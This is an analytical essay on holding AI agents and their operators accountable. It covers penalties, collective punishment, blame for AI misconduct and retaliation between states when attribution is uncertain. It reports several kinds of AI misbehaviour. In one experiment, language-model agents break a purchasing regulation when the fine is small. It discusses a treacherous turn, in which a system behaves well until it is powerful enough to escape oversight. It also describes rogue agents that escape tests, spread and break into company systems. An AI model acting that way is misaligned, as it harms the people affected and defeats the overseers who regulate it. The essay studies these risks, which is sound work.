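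Arbel and colleagues expect confiscation to meet the third condition for almost any agent, because money and computing power are useful for almost any goal. But an agent first needs something to lose, which the algorithmic corporation is meant to provide. An AI system would hold the company's master key and could give other systems limited powers to act for the company. It would have good reason to choose them carefully, since any of them could waste the company's assets or expose it to a lawsuit. Companies whose agents worked against one another would tend to run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents, so a court could penalise a company without working out the goals of each system inside it.

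Penalties can deter AI agents if the agents change their behavior to avoid them, even if they feel nothing. This answers the objection that penalties work on people through fear and pain. Tests of whether agents respond this way have had mixed results so far.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt stated the rule firmly and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell from 100 per cent to 34 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 48 per cent for Gemma 4, though five models still complied every time. When an audit was likely and the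 fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100 per cent.

Some of the AI models thus responded to the numbers much as Becker's model predicts, but his model does not explain why a weak penalty led to more harm than no penalty. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated the fine as a price. If AI agents respond in the same way, telling them that investigators rarely trace violations could make them less law-abiding than telling them nothing.

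In a version with softer wording and the small fine, news that another company had been fined raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent. Under the same wording and fine, but with an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time.

The company, not the model, faced the fine in these tests, so Okamoto and colleagues measured how models weigh an employer's costs. The results matter for operators, whose agents may break the law to save them money, but they provide little evidence about whether a model would act to protect itself.

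*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) comes closer, because it let agents punish one another in a game about contributing tokens. The option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but slightly lowered those of the language models, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens depending on the size of the model. In *Law in Silico* (2025), by contrast, simulated citizens played by a language model committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment. This is weak evidence of deterrence, since a model playing a citizen may only be predicting what a person would do.

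None of this research tested the strongest models now available, which may pursue goals more consistently. Even so, an agent that exists for only a few minutes has little reason to care about a lawsuit months later, unless it shares its goals with AI systems that will still be running then.

A more serious objection is that an AI system might behave well only until it is powerful enough that it no longer has to. Safety researchers call this a treacherous turn, and a company of its own could give such a system the resources it needs. Arbel and colleagues reply that the system would seek resources anyway, and that authorities can at least monitor and confiscate what a registered company holds. A system that can prosper lawfully also has less to gain from breaking the law, and other AI-run companies would have an interest in stopping one that did.

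That reply is reasonable while courts remain stronger than the agents they regulate. In terms of Becker's model, a system that expects to escape or overpower the authorities puts the chance of a sanction close to zero, so the certainty of being identified does not deter it.

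## When does one AI-caused harm bring punishment on a whole group?

A victim who knows that an AI agent did the damage, but not whose agent it was, may try to punish everyone who runs one, whereas Becker's model assumes that only the guilty are punished. Social scientists have studied the same choice in feuds between villages and ethnic groups, where people can often identify a stranger's group but not the stranger.

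### Two ways to keep the peace

Ethnic groups are at peace with their neighbours far more often than they fight them. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, Fearon and Laitin (1996) tried to explain why. In their model, people from two groups meet at random and either deal fairly or cheat. Everyone knows how members of their own group have behaved, but sees an outsider only as a member of the other group. So someone cheated by an outsider cannot identify the cheat later.

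Fearon and Laitin found that two patterns of behaviour can keep people honest anyway. Each is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour. In a spiral equilibrium, a dispute between two people quickly spreads to others in both groups, and fear of this stops people from starting one. In an in-group policing equilibrium, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the culprit's own group to find and punish him.

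Suppose two villages have 100 people each. Trade with the other village earns every villager 1 a month, and cheating an outsider earns 5 once. If any cheating stops all trade for six months, a cheat gains 5 but loses 6, so he stays honest. Now suppose trade continues, but the cheat's own village has a 50% chance of identifying him and fines him 12 if it does. His expected loss is again 6.

The two threats deter equally well, but the spiral does far more damage when someone cheats anyway, or only seems to have cheated. Under the spiral, 200 people lose a total of 1,200, while under policing one person loses at most 12. Wilson (2015), in *Social identity, cross-cutting cleavages, and explaining the breakdown of interethnic cooperation*, extends the model to any number of groups of any size and considers in-group policing more stable. Policing also seems better for AI agents, which often cause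 harm that nobody intended.

In-group policing works only if the culprit's group can identify him and outsiders trust the group to act. A model provider can police its own customers, as Anthropic did when it banned the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign, but it cannot police a rival's. If a provider deals with every incident in private, outsiders cannot see that anyone has been punished, so they have little reason not to retaliate against the whole group.

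### Why avengers attack a group

According to one report, a Nyakyusa husband in Tanzania who could not find his wife's lover might kill anyone from the lover's village, and the two villages often went to war as a result. Nakao and Chai (2011) use this example in *Criminal conflict as collective punishment* to introduce three explanations of why one person's crime can set whole communities against each other.

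The first explanation is that the avengers cannot identify the culprit. If they know only his accent or language, they can punish him only by punishing everyone who shares it. Nakao and Chai think this explains only part of the pattern. Witnesses may also know a culprit's height, age or eye colour, yet feuds between tall and short people are practically unheard of. Some conflicts also broke out even though the victims knew exactly who had wronged them.

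The second explanation is that punishing a group hurts a culprit who cares about its members. One Native American family answered a killing by sending a man to kill the murderer's dearest friend, reasoning that this would hurt the murderer more than his own death. Nakao and Chai found no other feud like it. The threat of group punishment would be even weaker against an AI company, which may profit when its rivals suffer. It could matter more against AI systems if copies of a model care what happens to one another.

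The third explanation is that avengers attack the group to make it control its own members. Neighbours can watch and shun a troublemaker more easily than outsiders can. Around Point Barrow in Alaska, for instance, Eskimo communities reportedly withdrew support from quarrelsome men, and expelled them if necessary, because they feared a feud.

Nakao and Chai find more cases that fit this explanation than fit the other two, but they collected examples and did not count cases systematically. *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* finds that explanations of this kind, in which punishing a group encourages it to police itself, account for only a small subset of the collective punishments the Athenians used.

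Better tracing would remove only the first of these motives. A government that wants AI companies to watch one another could still penalise all of them after learning which one was at fault.

Community pressure can also widen a conflict. Nakao and Chai describe meta-norms, under which people punish anyone who refuses to join in a punishment. In Texas in 1930, a white mob trying to murder a Black prisoner also lynched white bystanders who would not take part. Because the mob targeted these bystanders for refusing, knowing who had committed the original offence would not have protected them.

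### Ten firms and a penalty of 1,000

In *Collective Sanctions* (2003), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued that penalizing a whole group can make sense even if its members don't share the wrongdoer's guilt. They may be better able than the state to identify, monitor and control the wrongdoer, and the threat of a penalty gives them a reason to do so. Nakao and Chai give everyday examples. Borrowers who are jointly liable for a small loan press one another to repay, and co-authors who would share the blame for plagiarism have reason to check one another's work.

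Suppose ten firms run similar AI agents, one agent causes a serious harm, and the penalty is 1,000.

| Who pays | Cost to the culprit | Cost to each innocent firm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit, after a successful trace | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| All ten firms, in equal shares | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| All ten firms, in full | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A firm that could prevent the harm for 300 has a financial reason to do so if it expects to pay 1,000, but not if it expects to pay 100. Market-share liability weakens the reason to take care in the same way, because it spreads each loss across the sector. Charging every firm the full amount makes the culprit pay 1,000 again, but it also takes 9,000 from nine firms that did nothing.

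Full penalties for everyone may still deter very little. Suppose the regulator imposes them at most once a year, however many harms occur, and each firm independently has the same chance *p* of causing one. A firm that eliminates its own risk avoids the penalty only in years when none of the other nine causes a harm. On average its care saves it:

*p* × (1 − *p*)⁹ × 1,000

| Each firm's yearly chance of causing harm | Saving from perfect care if only the culprit pays | Saving if any harm brings the full penalty on all ten |
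|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9 |
| 5% | 50 | 32 |
| 20% | 200 | 27 |

When harms are rare, the collective penalty gives firms almost as much incentive to take care as tracing does. But if each firm has a 20 per cent chance of causing harm, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine will trigger the penalty, so a careful firm will probably pay anyway. The regulator could restore the saving from taking care to 200 by charging every firm a separate full penalty for each harm, but each firm would then expect to pay 1,800 a year for harms the other nine caused.

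Levinson's argument also depends on the firms starting to watch one another. An innocent firm facing the full penalty would pay up to 1,000 to stop a harm it knew was coming, but it would have no such reason to pay if only the culprit were penalized. However, each of the nine would prefer that another firm pay for the watching, and competitors can see very little of one another's systems. The broadband agency cannot read another agency's logs, but its model provider can read the logs of both, so a provider and its customers are a more promising group for self-policing than a whole industry.

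A group penalty can also encourage concealment. If any reported harm costs all ten firms 1,000, a firm that discovers a rival's accident has good reason not to report it. The regulator could remove that reason by waiving the penalty for the other firms once they identify the culprit, but this works only if they have the records to do so.

### Does group punishment work in experiments?

Collective punishment has reduced cheating in recent experiments. Schild's *When everyone pays for the wrongdoings of a few* summarises six studies in Denmark, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had 11,020 participants in total, according to *Testing the Effectiveness and Endorsement of Collective Punishment*. In four of the studies, people privately wrote down a number, saw a random number on a screen, and earned money if they reported a match. Nobody could prove that any one person had lied,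 but the researchers could tell that a group had lied because it reported more matches than chance would produce. Collective punishment reduced dishonesty by roughly 40 per cent compared with the control conditions, about as much as individual punishment does in other studies.

In a smaller project, penalties aimed at a whole group reduced cheating more than penalties aimed only at individuals, according to Aarhus University's *Punishing the whole group, not just the individual, may be a stronger way to reduce dishonest behaviour*. The university suggests that concern for others may partly explain this.

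If that is right, the results may not carry over to companies. A person may hesitate to cost fellow participants money, but a company might welcome fines on its competitors. The researchers also imposed the penalty as announced, while a real firm may doubt that a regulator would be willing to punish an entire industry.

Consent may also make a difference. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* reports an experiment in which people cooperated more under collective punishment than under individual punishment or none, and attributes this to combining a collective penalty with a commitment to accept it. The experiment is closer to an industry body whose members agree in advance to share penalties than to a government that imposes them after an accident.

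### Does blame spread from one AI to all of them?

The experiments on AI have mostly measured blame, which is a judgment about who did wrong, rather than retaliation, which is action taken in response. Someone may think worse of every AI system after one misbehaves and still take no action against any company.

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked Americans to read about a chatbot or human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and the group it belonged to were to act immorally.

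In the first experiment, with 720 participants, the group was either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant was named Ezal, and the groups were AIs in general and humans in general.

| Group that participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After misconduct by one member |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human personal assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
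| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

When an assistant behaved badly, people thought worse of similar assistants, and the size of this effect did not differ significantly between human and AI assistants. Only the AI's misconduct affected ratings of its entire kind. Negative ratings rose by 1.1 points for AIs in general, compared with 2.8 points for the AI responsible. Participants' ratings of how much AIs in general deserve moral concern also fell from 4.28 to 3.65.

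The difference in how far blame spread can fairly be called a double standard, but even after the misconduct, participants rated AIs in general as less likely to act immorally than humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. That view may be partly right, because thousands of agents can run on the same model, so misconduct by one copy is evidence about the others in a way that one secretary's misconduct is not evidence about all humans.

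Giving the AI a name did not stop the blame from spreading, which suggests that identifying the culprit may not be enough to protect other AI systems' reputations. But participants in every version knew which assistant was responsible, so the experiments cannot show whether blame would have spread further if they had not known. The questions were also about AIs, not the companies behind them that would suffer a boycott or a fine.

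A second set of experiments examined how people divide blame for a harm. In Carro and Lagnado's (2026) *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, people in the United Kingdom and the United States read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100. In the first of five studies, 50 participants read that a user had told the system only to make money and that the system itself had chosen to hack. They gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45.

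The later studies each recruited about 160 people and changed one part of the story:

- **The user ordered the hacking.** Blame for the user averaged 87, and blame for the AI 47.
- **The roles changed places.** When an AI gave the order and a human carried out the hacking, the human got 87 for doing what had earned the AI 47.
- **The developer had skipped its safety tests.** Participants saw the developer as about as much of a cause as the AI. Ratings of the user fell, while those of the AI barely changed.
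- **The AI had two parts.** When the system consisted of a language model that planned and a tool that acted, and the user had only asked for money, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28.

Adding another party or component thus tended to shift blame away from the user, even though participants could have given everyone a high score. An operator of a complicated agent might be blamed less as a result. Developers may not get the same leniency, since participants judged the developer about as harshly for skipping the tests as for ignoring bad results. Participants were reacting to short invented stories, and none had to decide on a penalty.

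In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) raise a similar concern, arguing that people who cannot see how a system reached a decision are more likely to blame the visible AI than the institutions behind it. But they make a different recommendation, which is that investigators should use such blame as a clue. For instance, if people complain that they could not overrule a system, investigators should look at who took that power away from them. This is an opinion article with no new data, but its advice would help turn anger at "the AI" into questions about particular decisions.

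*Understanding collective punishment*, a review of 47 studies, finds that people are more likely to punish a whole group if it seems to be a tight unit, which psychologists call entitativity. Pereira and van Prooijen (2018), in *Why we sometimes punish the innocent*, explain that the members of such a group look similar and interchangeable. AI companies may look this way to outsiders when they sell similar products and use the same testing contractor. These studies concern groups of people, so we can only guess whether this would lead anyone to punish the whole industry.

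### Who faced the response to the 2026 intrusions?

If failing to identify the culprit were enough to cause collective retaliation, it would have been most likely to do so in July 2026, before the public knew whose agents had broken into Hugging Face. But OpenAI came forward within five days of the disclosure, so governments and courts had almost no time to act against the industry before they knew who was responsible.

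The later reactions are more informative, because everyone knew whose agents they were:

| Reaction | Type | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen US states told OpenAI to preserve its documents | Official inquiry | A named company |
| The non-profit LASST asked a court to bar OpenAI from further unauthorised access | Public campaign through the courts | A named company |
| The FBI's director said the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes | Statement of enforcement policy | Individual wrongdoers |
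| Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law making companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did | Proposed law | The whole industry |

The first three fit the idea that tracing harm directs the response at those responsible. The states and LASST had a company to write to and sue, and neither action imposed anything on OpenAI's competitors.

Hugging Face's chief executive knew exactly who had broken into his company and still wanted a rule for everyone, so a failure to trace the break-in does not explain the proposed law. The simplest explanation is that he expected other companies' agents to do similar things and wanted outsiders to be able to find out what had happened.

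This evidence is thin because it covers only a handful of reactions to one series of accidents, and OpenAI had named itself, which made it easy for critics to single out. There is no equally serious intrusion with an unknown culprit to compare it with. The case also differs from the ten-firm example, where nine firms were innocent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had incidents, so a measure against the leading developers would mostly have affected companies whose models had entered someone else's systems.

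### Safety rules and punishments

A rule can apply to a whole industry without being a punishment. The broadband agency's restriction on whom its agent may contact would prevent harm worth four times its cost. A regulator would therefore have good reason to require a similar restriction of every operator, even if no agent had ever written to a stranger.

A fine of 1,000 on every firm because one agent did harm is a punishment, since even a firm that had taken every precaution would have to pay. A temporary ban on all agents is harder to classify, because it might be a reprisal or, if nobody can yet tell which agents are safe, a reasonable precaution. It is more likely to be a precaution if a firm can get out of the ban by showing that its own agents are under control.

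An industry's legal burdens can also change for reasons unrelated to the latest scandal. California's SB 53 had applied to frontier developers since January 2026, so it cannot have been a reaction to what happened in July. The European Union's postponement of its rules for high-risk systems appeared three days after OpenAI's admission, far too soon to have been a response to the attack.

*Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (2023) defines collective punishment much more broadly, including mass arrests, sobriety checkpoints and profiling, because they restrict many people's freedom in order to catch one offender. On that definition, ordering ten developers to hand over their logs to find one rogue agent would be a collective punishment. The word "punishment" seems too strong if the order ends once investigators have found the agent, but the nine innocent developers would still bear the burden of the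 search. Better tracing would reduce that burden, because a developer that can find a canary in its own logs would not need to open all of them to investigators.

An accident at one company can also be evidence of danger at another. Irregular's test environments were involved in incidents at four developers, so a regulator would have had good reason to inspect the test environments of its other clients. Those clients might have been relying on the same faulty equipment, so inspecting them would not be guilt by association. A developer that ran its own tests on separate systems could fairly object to the same inspection, unless the regulator had other reasons to think those systems were unsafe.

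## How does doubt about the attacker affect retaliation between states?

A state that retaliates against the wrong country may start a war, a mistake harder to correct than a regulator's inspection of the wrong company. In 1998 the US Department of Defense discovered that intruders were taking sensitive data from military networks. The US was then preparing for possible military action in Iraq, and the intrusions came through Abu Dhabi. Investigators in the case, called Solar Sunrise, at first blamed Iraq. The US even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

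### A model of retaliation under doubt

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, use this case and others to motivate a mathematical model. It has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and it decides whether to take it. The defender then receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence about what happened, such as the location of the servers and the style of the code. The signal is noisy, so the defender can make three kinds of error:

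| Error | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The defender perceives an attack that did not happen | In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired hackers to simulate one. |
| Detection failure | The defender misses a real attack | Iran blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or domestic sabotage when the Stuxnet worm damaged its nuclear centrifuges. |
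| Misidentification | The defender blames the wrong attacker | Solar Sunrise |

An attacker gains *x* by striking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses *K* when somebody attacks it. Retaliating against the culprit wins back part of that loss, *y*, for instance by disrupting the attack. Retaliating against an innocent state brings the same benefit but costs 1, which leaves the defender worse off than if it had done nothing. Each side therefore follows a simple rule:

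- An attacker strikes if *x* is larger than the amount by which striking raises its chance of suffering retaliation.
- The defender retaliates against a suspect if the probability of its guilt is higher than 1 − *y*.

In Becker's model of a single offender, the chance of identification is fixed, but between states it also depends on how the other potential attackers behave.

### How one aggressor gives cover to the others

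Suppose a defender knows that either A or B attacked it, and its evidence points to the right one 70 per cent of the time. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities, before anyone looks at the evidence, that the attacker was A or B. If the evidence points to B, Bayes' rule gives the probability that B is guilty:

0.7*b* / (0.7*b* + 0.3*a*)

If A and B are equally likely to attack, the probability that B was the attacker is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.15), or 0.70. If A is three times as likely to attack, it is 0.175 / (0.175 + 0.225), or about 0.44. A defender that retaliates only when this probability is at least 0.5 would then stop retaliating against B, even though neither the quality of the evidence nor B's behaviour has changed.

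B used to face retaliation after 70 per cent of its attacks and now faces none, so it has reason to attack more. It can do so without facing retaliation until A is only about 2.3 times as likely as B to attack. If A attacks 30 times in a decade, B can go from 10 attacks to 12. B's extra attacks make A slightly less suspect, which may embolden A if the defender wants to be very sure before it retaliates.

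This spiral has a limit because suspicion depends on how often each attacker strikes relative to the others. If A and B both doubled their attacks, each would be as suspect as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always settles at a single set of attack rates.

"Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution" concludes that a state cannot deter its adversaries one at a time. The US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy concentrated on China and Russia. In the paper's model, such a focus encourages other countries to attack, which then makes it harder to tell whether China or Russia is behind any given attack.

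### False flags

An attacker can also plant evidence that points to a state more likely to be suspected. According to US officials, Russia's military intelligence agency attacked computers during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, using North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was an obvious suspect because it had already hacked Sony Pictures and other targets. Russian hackers have also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East.

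Baliga and colleagues extend their model to let one attacker imitate the others. It prefers to imitate states that attack often, that are easy to copy, and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. The last trait helps because, if a country's attacks nearly always leave recognisable traces, a defender who finds those traces will be confident that the country is responsible.

The risk of false flags can also protect a state with a bad reputation. In 2009, researchers traced an espionage network called GhostNet to China, but could not rule out that another state had worked through Chinese computers to mislead them. The US appears to have been very reluctant to retaliate, and Baliga and colleagues think worries about false flags were a key reason.

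These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The false flags in Russia's attacks are known because investigators saw through them, and a completely successful false flag would still be recorded as someone else's attack.

### When better attribution helps and when it backfires

Better evidence does not always improve deterrence, because attackers adapt to it:

| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
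|---|---|---|
| It detects attacks it used to miss, and always identifies the culprit | Stronger | Culprits face more retaliation, and innocent states face no more than before |
| It detects more attacks, and identifies culprits as well as before | Stronger | A perceived attack is more likely to be real |
| It has fewer false alarms | Stronger | It can retaliate with more confidence |
| It misses attacks that it used to notice but could not pin on the culprit | Stronger | The culprit was escaping anyway, and evidence against others becomes clearer |
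| It detects more attacks whose culprits are hard to identify | Can be weaker | The new cases blur evidence that used to point clearly to someone |
| It finds conclusive proof in some of the cases where it would have retaliated anyway | Can be weaker | When the proof is missing, it starts to doubt its other evidence |

Baliga and colleagues illustrate the danger of detecting attacks without identifying the culprits with an invented example. Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks. Their numbers imply the following chain of events:

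1. Evidence that used to prove Saudi guilt now makes it only 38 per cent likely, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia.
2. Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity.
3. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli. Evidence pointing to Israel used to make its guilt 76 per cent likely, but this falls to 62 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well.
4. Israel also starts attacking at every opportunity.

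Another example shows how a search for certainty can backfire. The US discovers that it can identify a quarter of North Korean attacks by a snippet of code that nobody else uses. Before this discovery, an apparent attack from North Korean servers was 50 per cent likely to be real, which was just enough for the US to retaliate some of the time. Now, if the US doesn't find the snippet, the same evidence implies only a 40 per cent chance of an attack, which is too low for it to retaliate. North Korea responds by raising its attack rate from 25 to 33 per cent of its opportunities, because certain retaliation after only a quarter of attacks is too rare to deter it.

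Both results assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. A secret improvement in that evidence can only help the defender.

### Committing in advance

After an attack, a defender can no longer prevent it, so it weighs the benefit of hitting the culprit against the risk of hitting someone else. A defender that sets its policy in advance can also consider the attacks that the policy will deter. It should therefore commit to retaliating more often, after some kinds of evidence, than it would later want to. In the model, this commitment leads every attacker to attack less.

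Retaliating more after every kind of evidence would be a mistake, because a larger share of weak signals are false alarms when attacks become rarer. In one of Baliga and colleagues' numerical examples, a defender that commits in advance to a retaliation policy is attacked at a quarter of opportunities instead of all of them. The defender would otherwise retaliate half the time after either strong or weak evidence, but under the commitment it retaliates 75 per cent of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence.

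This is an argument against Richard Clarke and Robert Knake's proposal to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. Under that rule, the government in Abu Dhabi might have answered for the work of three foreign teenagers. Baliga and colleagues would aim the extra threats at the states that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive ones. A state may be easy to deter because its attacks are easy to attribute or because a little more risk would dissuade it.

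In the model, giving the defender a milder weapon can weaken deterrence, because a defender unsure who attacked will be tempted to use it in place of a stronger one. Giving the defender a more destructive weapon always helps deterrence. That is a poor guide to policy on its own, because a country hit by mistake cannot hit back in this model. Baliga and colleagues suggest that if it could, retaliation might spread from one state to another, unless the victims could not tell who had struck them.

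### What international law requires

A state that is sure enough to retaliate under the model may still have no legal right to do so. The UN's International Law Commission adopted the main rules in 2001 as a set of articles, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as binding customary law.

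A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation to another state but is lawful as a response to that state's own wrongdoing. A government might, for instance, suspend an aviation agreement after a cyberattack. Several conditions apply:

- The other state must have committed an internationally wrongful act, which means that the conduct counts as its own and breached an obligation it owed.
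- As the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) put it, the injured state may act only against the responsible state, and only to induce it to comply with its obligations. Punishment is not a permitted aim.
- The measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It must be proportionate to the injury and must not involve force, which falls under separate rules on self-defence.
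- The injured state must normally first call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

The articles do not specify how sure a state has to be about the culprit. According to the Commission's commentary, however, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it targets the wrong country, it may have broken the law itself, even if the evidence looked good at the time.

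The acts of a state's organs, such as its army or ministries, count as acts of the state even when those organs disobey instructions. The same is true of private bodies to which the law gives governmental powers. Other private conduct counts only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. The International Court of Justice interpreted control narrowly in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The US had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels, but the court held that the US was responsible for their abuses only if it had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

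Under these rules, the break-in at Hugging Face was not an act of the United States merely because OpenAI is an American company. The same would be true of China if a Chinese company's agents had done it without state direction. But AISI is a British government body, so Britain could hardly disown AISI's agent by arguing that it had exceeded its instructions. Whether sending malicious code to a software project breached an obligation to another state is a separate question.

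A state can also be responsible for its own inaction. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate another state's rights. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to cyberattacks. A government that knew a rogue AI agent was running in its country and did nothing might breach this duty.

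### What AI changes

According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), AI's overall effect on attribution is unclear. Analysts can use AI to work through large amounts of evidence. But attackers can use it to copy someone else's style, and attackers who rely on similar AI tools may be hard to tell apart.

Even a modest loss of accuracy could matter a lot. In the example with two suspects, when the evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, B is safe from retaliation only if A is more than 2.3 times as likely to attack. If easy imitation reduced the accuracy to 55 per cent, B would be safe once A was just over 1.2 times as likely. AI may also add suspects. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts has been the main limit on cyber operations, and that AI will ease this shortage. Smaller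 states and private groups could then mount attacks that only a few countries can manage today.

Faster attacks leave less time to gather evidence. In the Hugging Face case, a week passed between the end of the intrusion and the match with OpenAI's evidence. A government whose power stations were failing might have to decide how to respond within hours, and its evidence at that point could be as misleading as the early evidence in Solar Sunrise.

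AI also makes it more likely that no state ordered the attack. Suppose an agent that has escaped from a company's test is as likely to be the culprit as A or B, and leaves traces that point to each of them half the time. If the evidence points to B, the probability that B is guilty is now

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

A defender that needs a 0.5 probability of guilt before retaliating would no longer retaliate against B or, by the same calculation, against A. Both could attack more safely and blame a runaway AI agent. That excuse would be easier to believe after the accidents of 2026. CSIS's *Red Kraken* calls the Hugging Face intrusion an early sign of a new age of cyber strategy.

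Model providers' logs could help show whether an incident was an accident. But if governments came to expect a match in some provider's logs, they might doubt good evidence whenever there was no match. A state that ran its own models would benefit from that doubt, because its attacks would not appear in an outside provider's logs.

### How officials responded in RAND's exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how people handled this kind of doubt in a simulated crisis. RAND, a US research organisation, ran the same two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, with different participants each time. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president.

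In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

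The participants' preferred response to the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war, and act assertively to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading |

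The participants thought the US could not mobilise against China while also asking for its help. Wrongly blaming China would therefore have punished an innocent state and alienated a country whose help the US needed to stop the real attacker.

All four groups discussed steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Participants also wanted better ways to find the origin or owner of an AI agent and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. In the second turn, all four groups thought cooperation with China was vital and wanted a back channel to Beijing that both sides had set up before any crisis.

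Uncertainty did not always make participants more cautious. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if it was disruptive. In Baliga and colleagues' model, doubt about who attacked only makes the defender hold back. A real government would be unsure both who had attacked and whether more attacks were coming.

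The exercises are better evidence of what decision-makers would want to know than of what they would do. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. Every group got the same information in the same order, so Smith and colleagues could not measure how knowing the attacker's identity from the start would have changed participants' decisions. They suggest letting future participants trace the attack.

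### Threats to sabotage AI projects

States might also attack one another's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

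In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on the grounds that nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can see who launched a missile. An AI system could imitate another country's code and methods, they argue, and an attack by a swarm of autonomous agents might have no clear operator to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a state sabotages a project that it sees as a threat, not in retaliation for an attack. They say the prospect of losing the project can deter its owner whether or not anyone could prove who was responsible.

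The reply works for the threat itself, since a saboteur does not need to trace an attack to choose a target. Being hard to trace may even make the threat more credible, because it lowers the saboteur's risk of reprisal. But attribution matters again once the sabotage has happened, because the victim has to decide whether to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the US said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The victim may also be unsure whether there was any sabotage, because training runs sometimes fail on their own.

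Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. The warning is of little use if the rival cannot tell who sent it or mistakes the sabotage for a technical fault. At least the target must therefore be able to trace early sabotage, which is hard to reconcile with keeping it covert.

False flags are a further danger. MAIM requires states to make known that they are prepared to sabotage one another, which would make them the first suspects whenever a project failed. If the US and China had both issued such threats, a third country could sabotage an American project and leave traces pointing to China. In Baliga and colleagues' model, an attacker would choose this kind of disguise. Hendrycks and Khoja propose verification measures and regular talks between rivals, which might help a wrongly accused state defend itself, but they do not discuss the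 risk of false flags.

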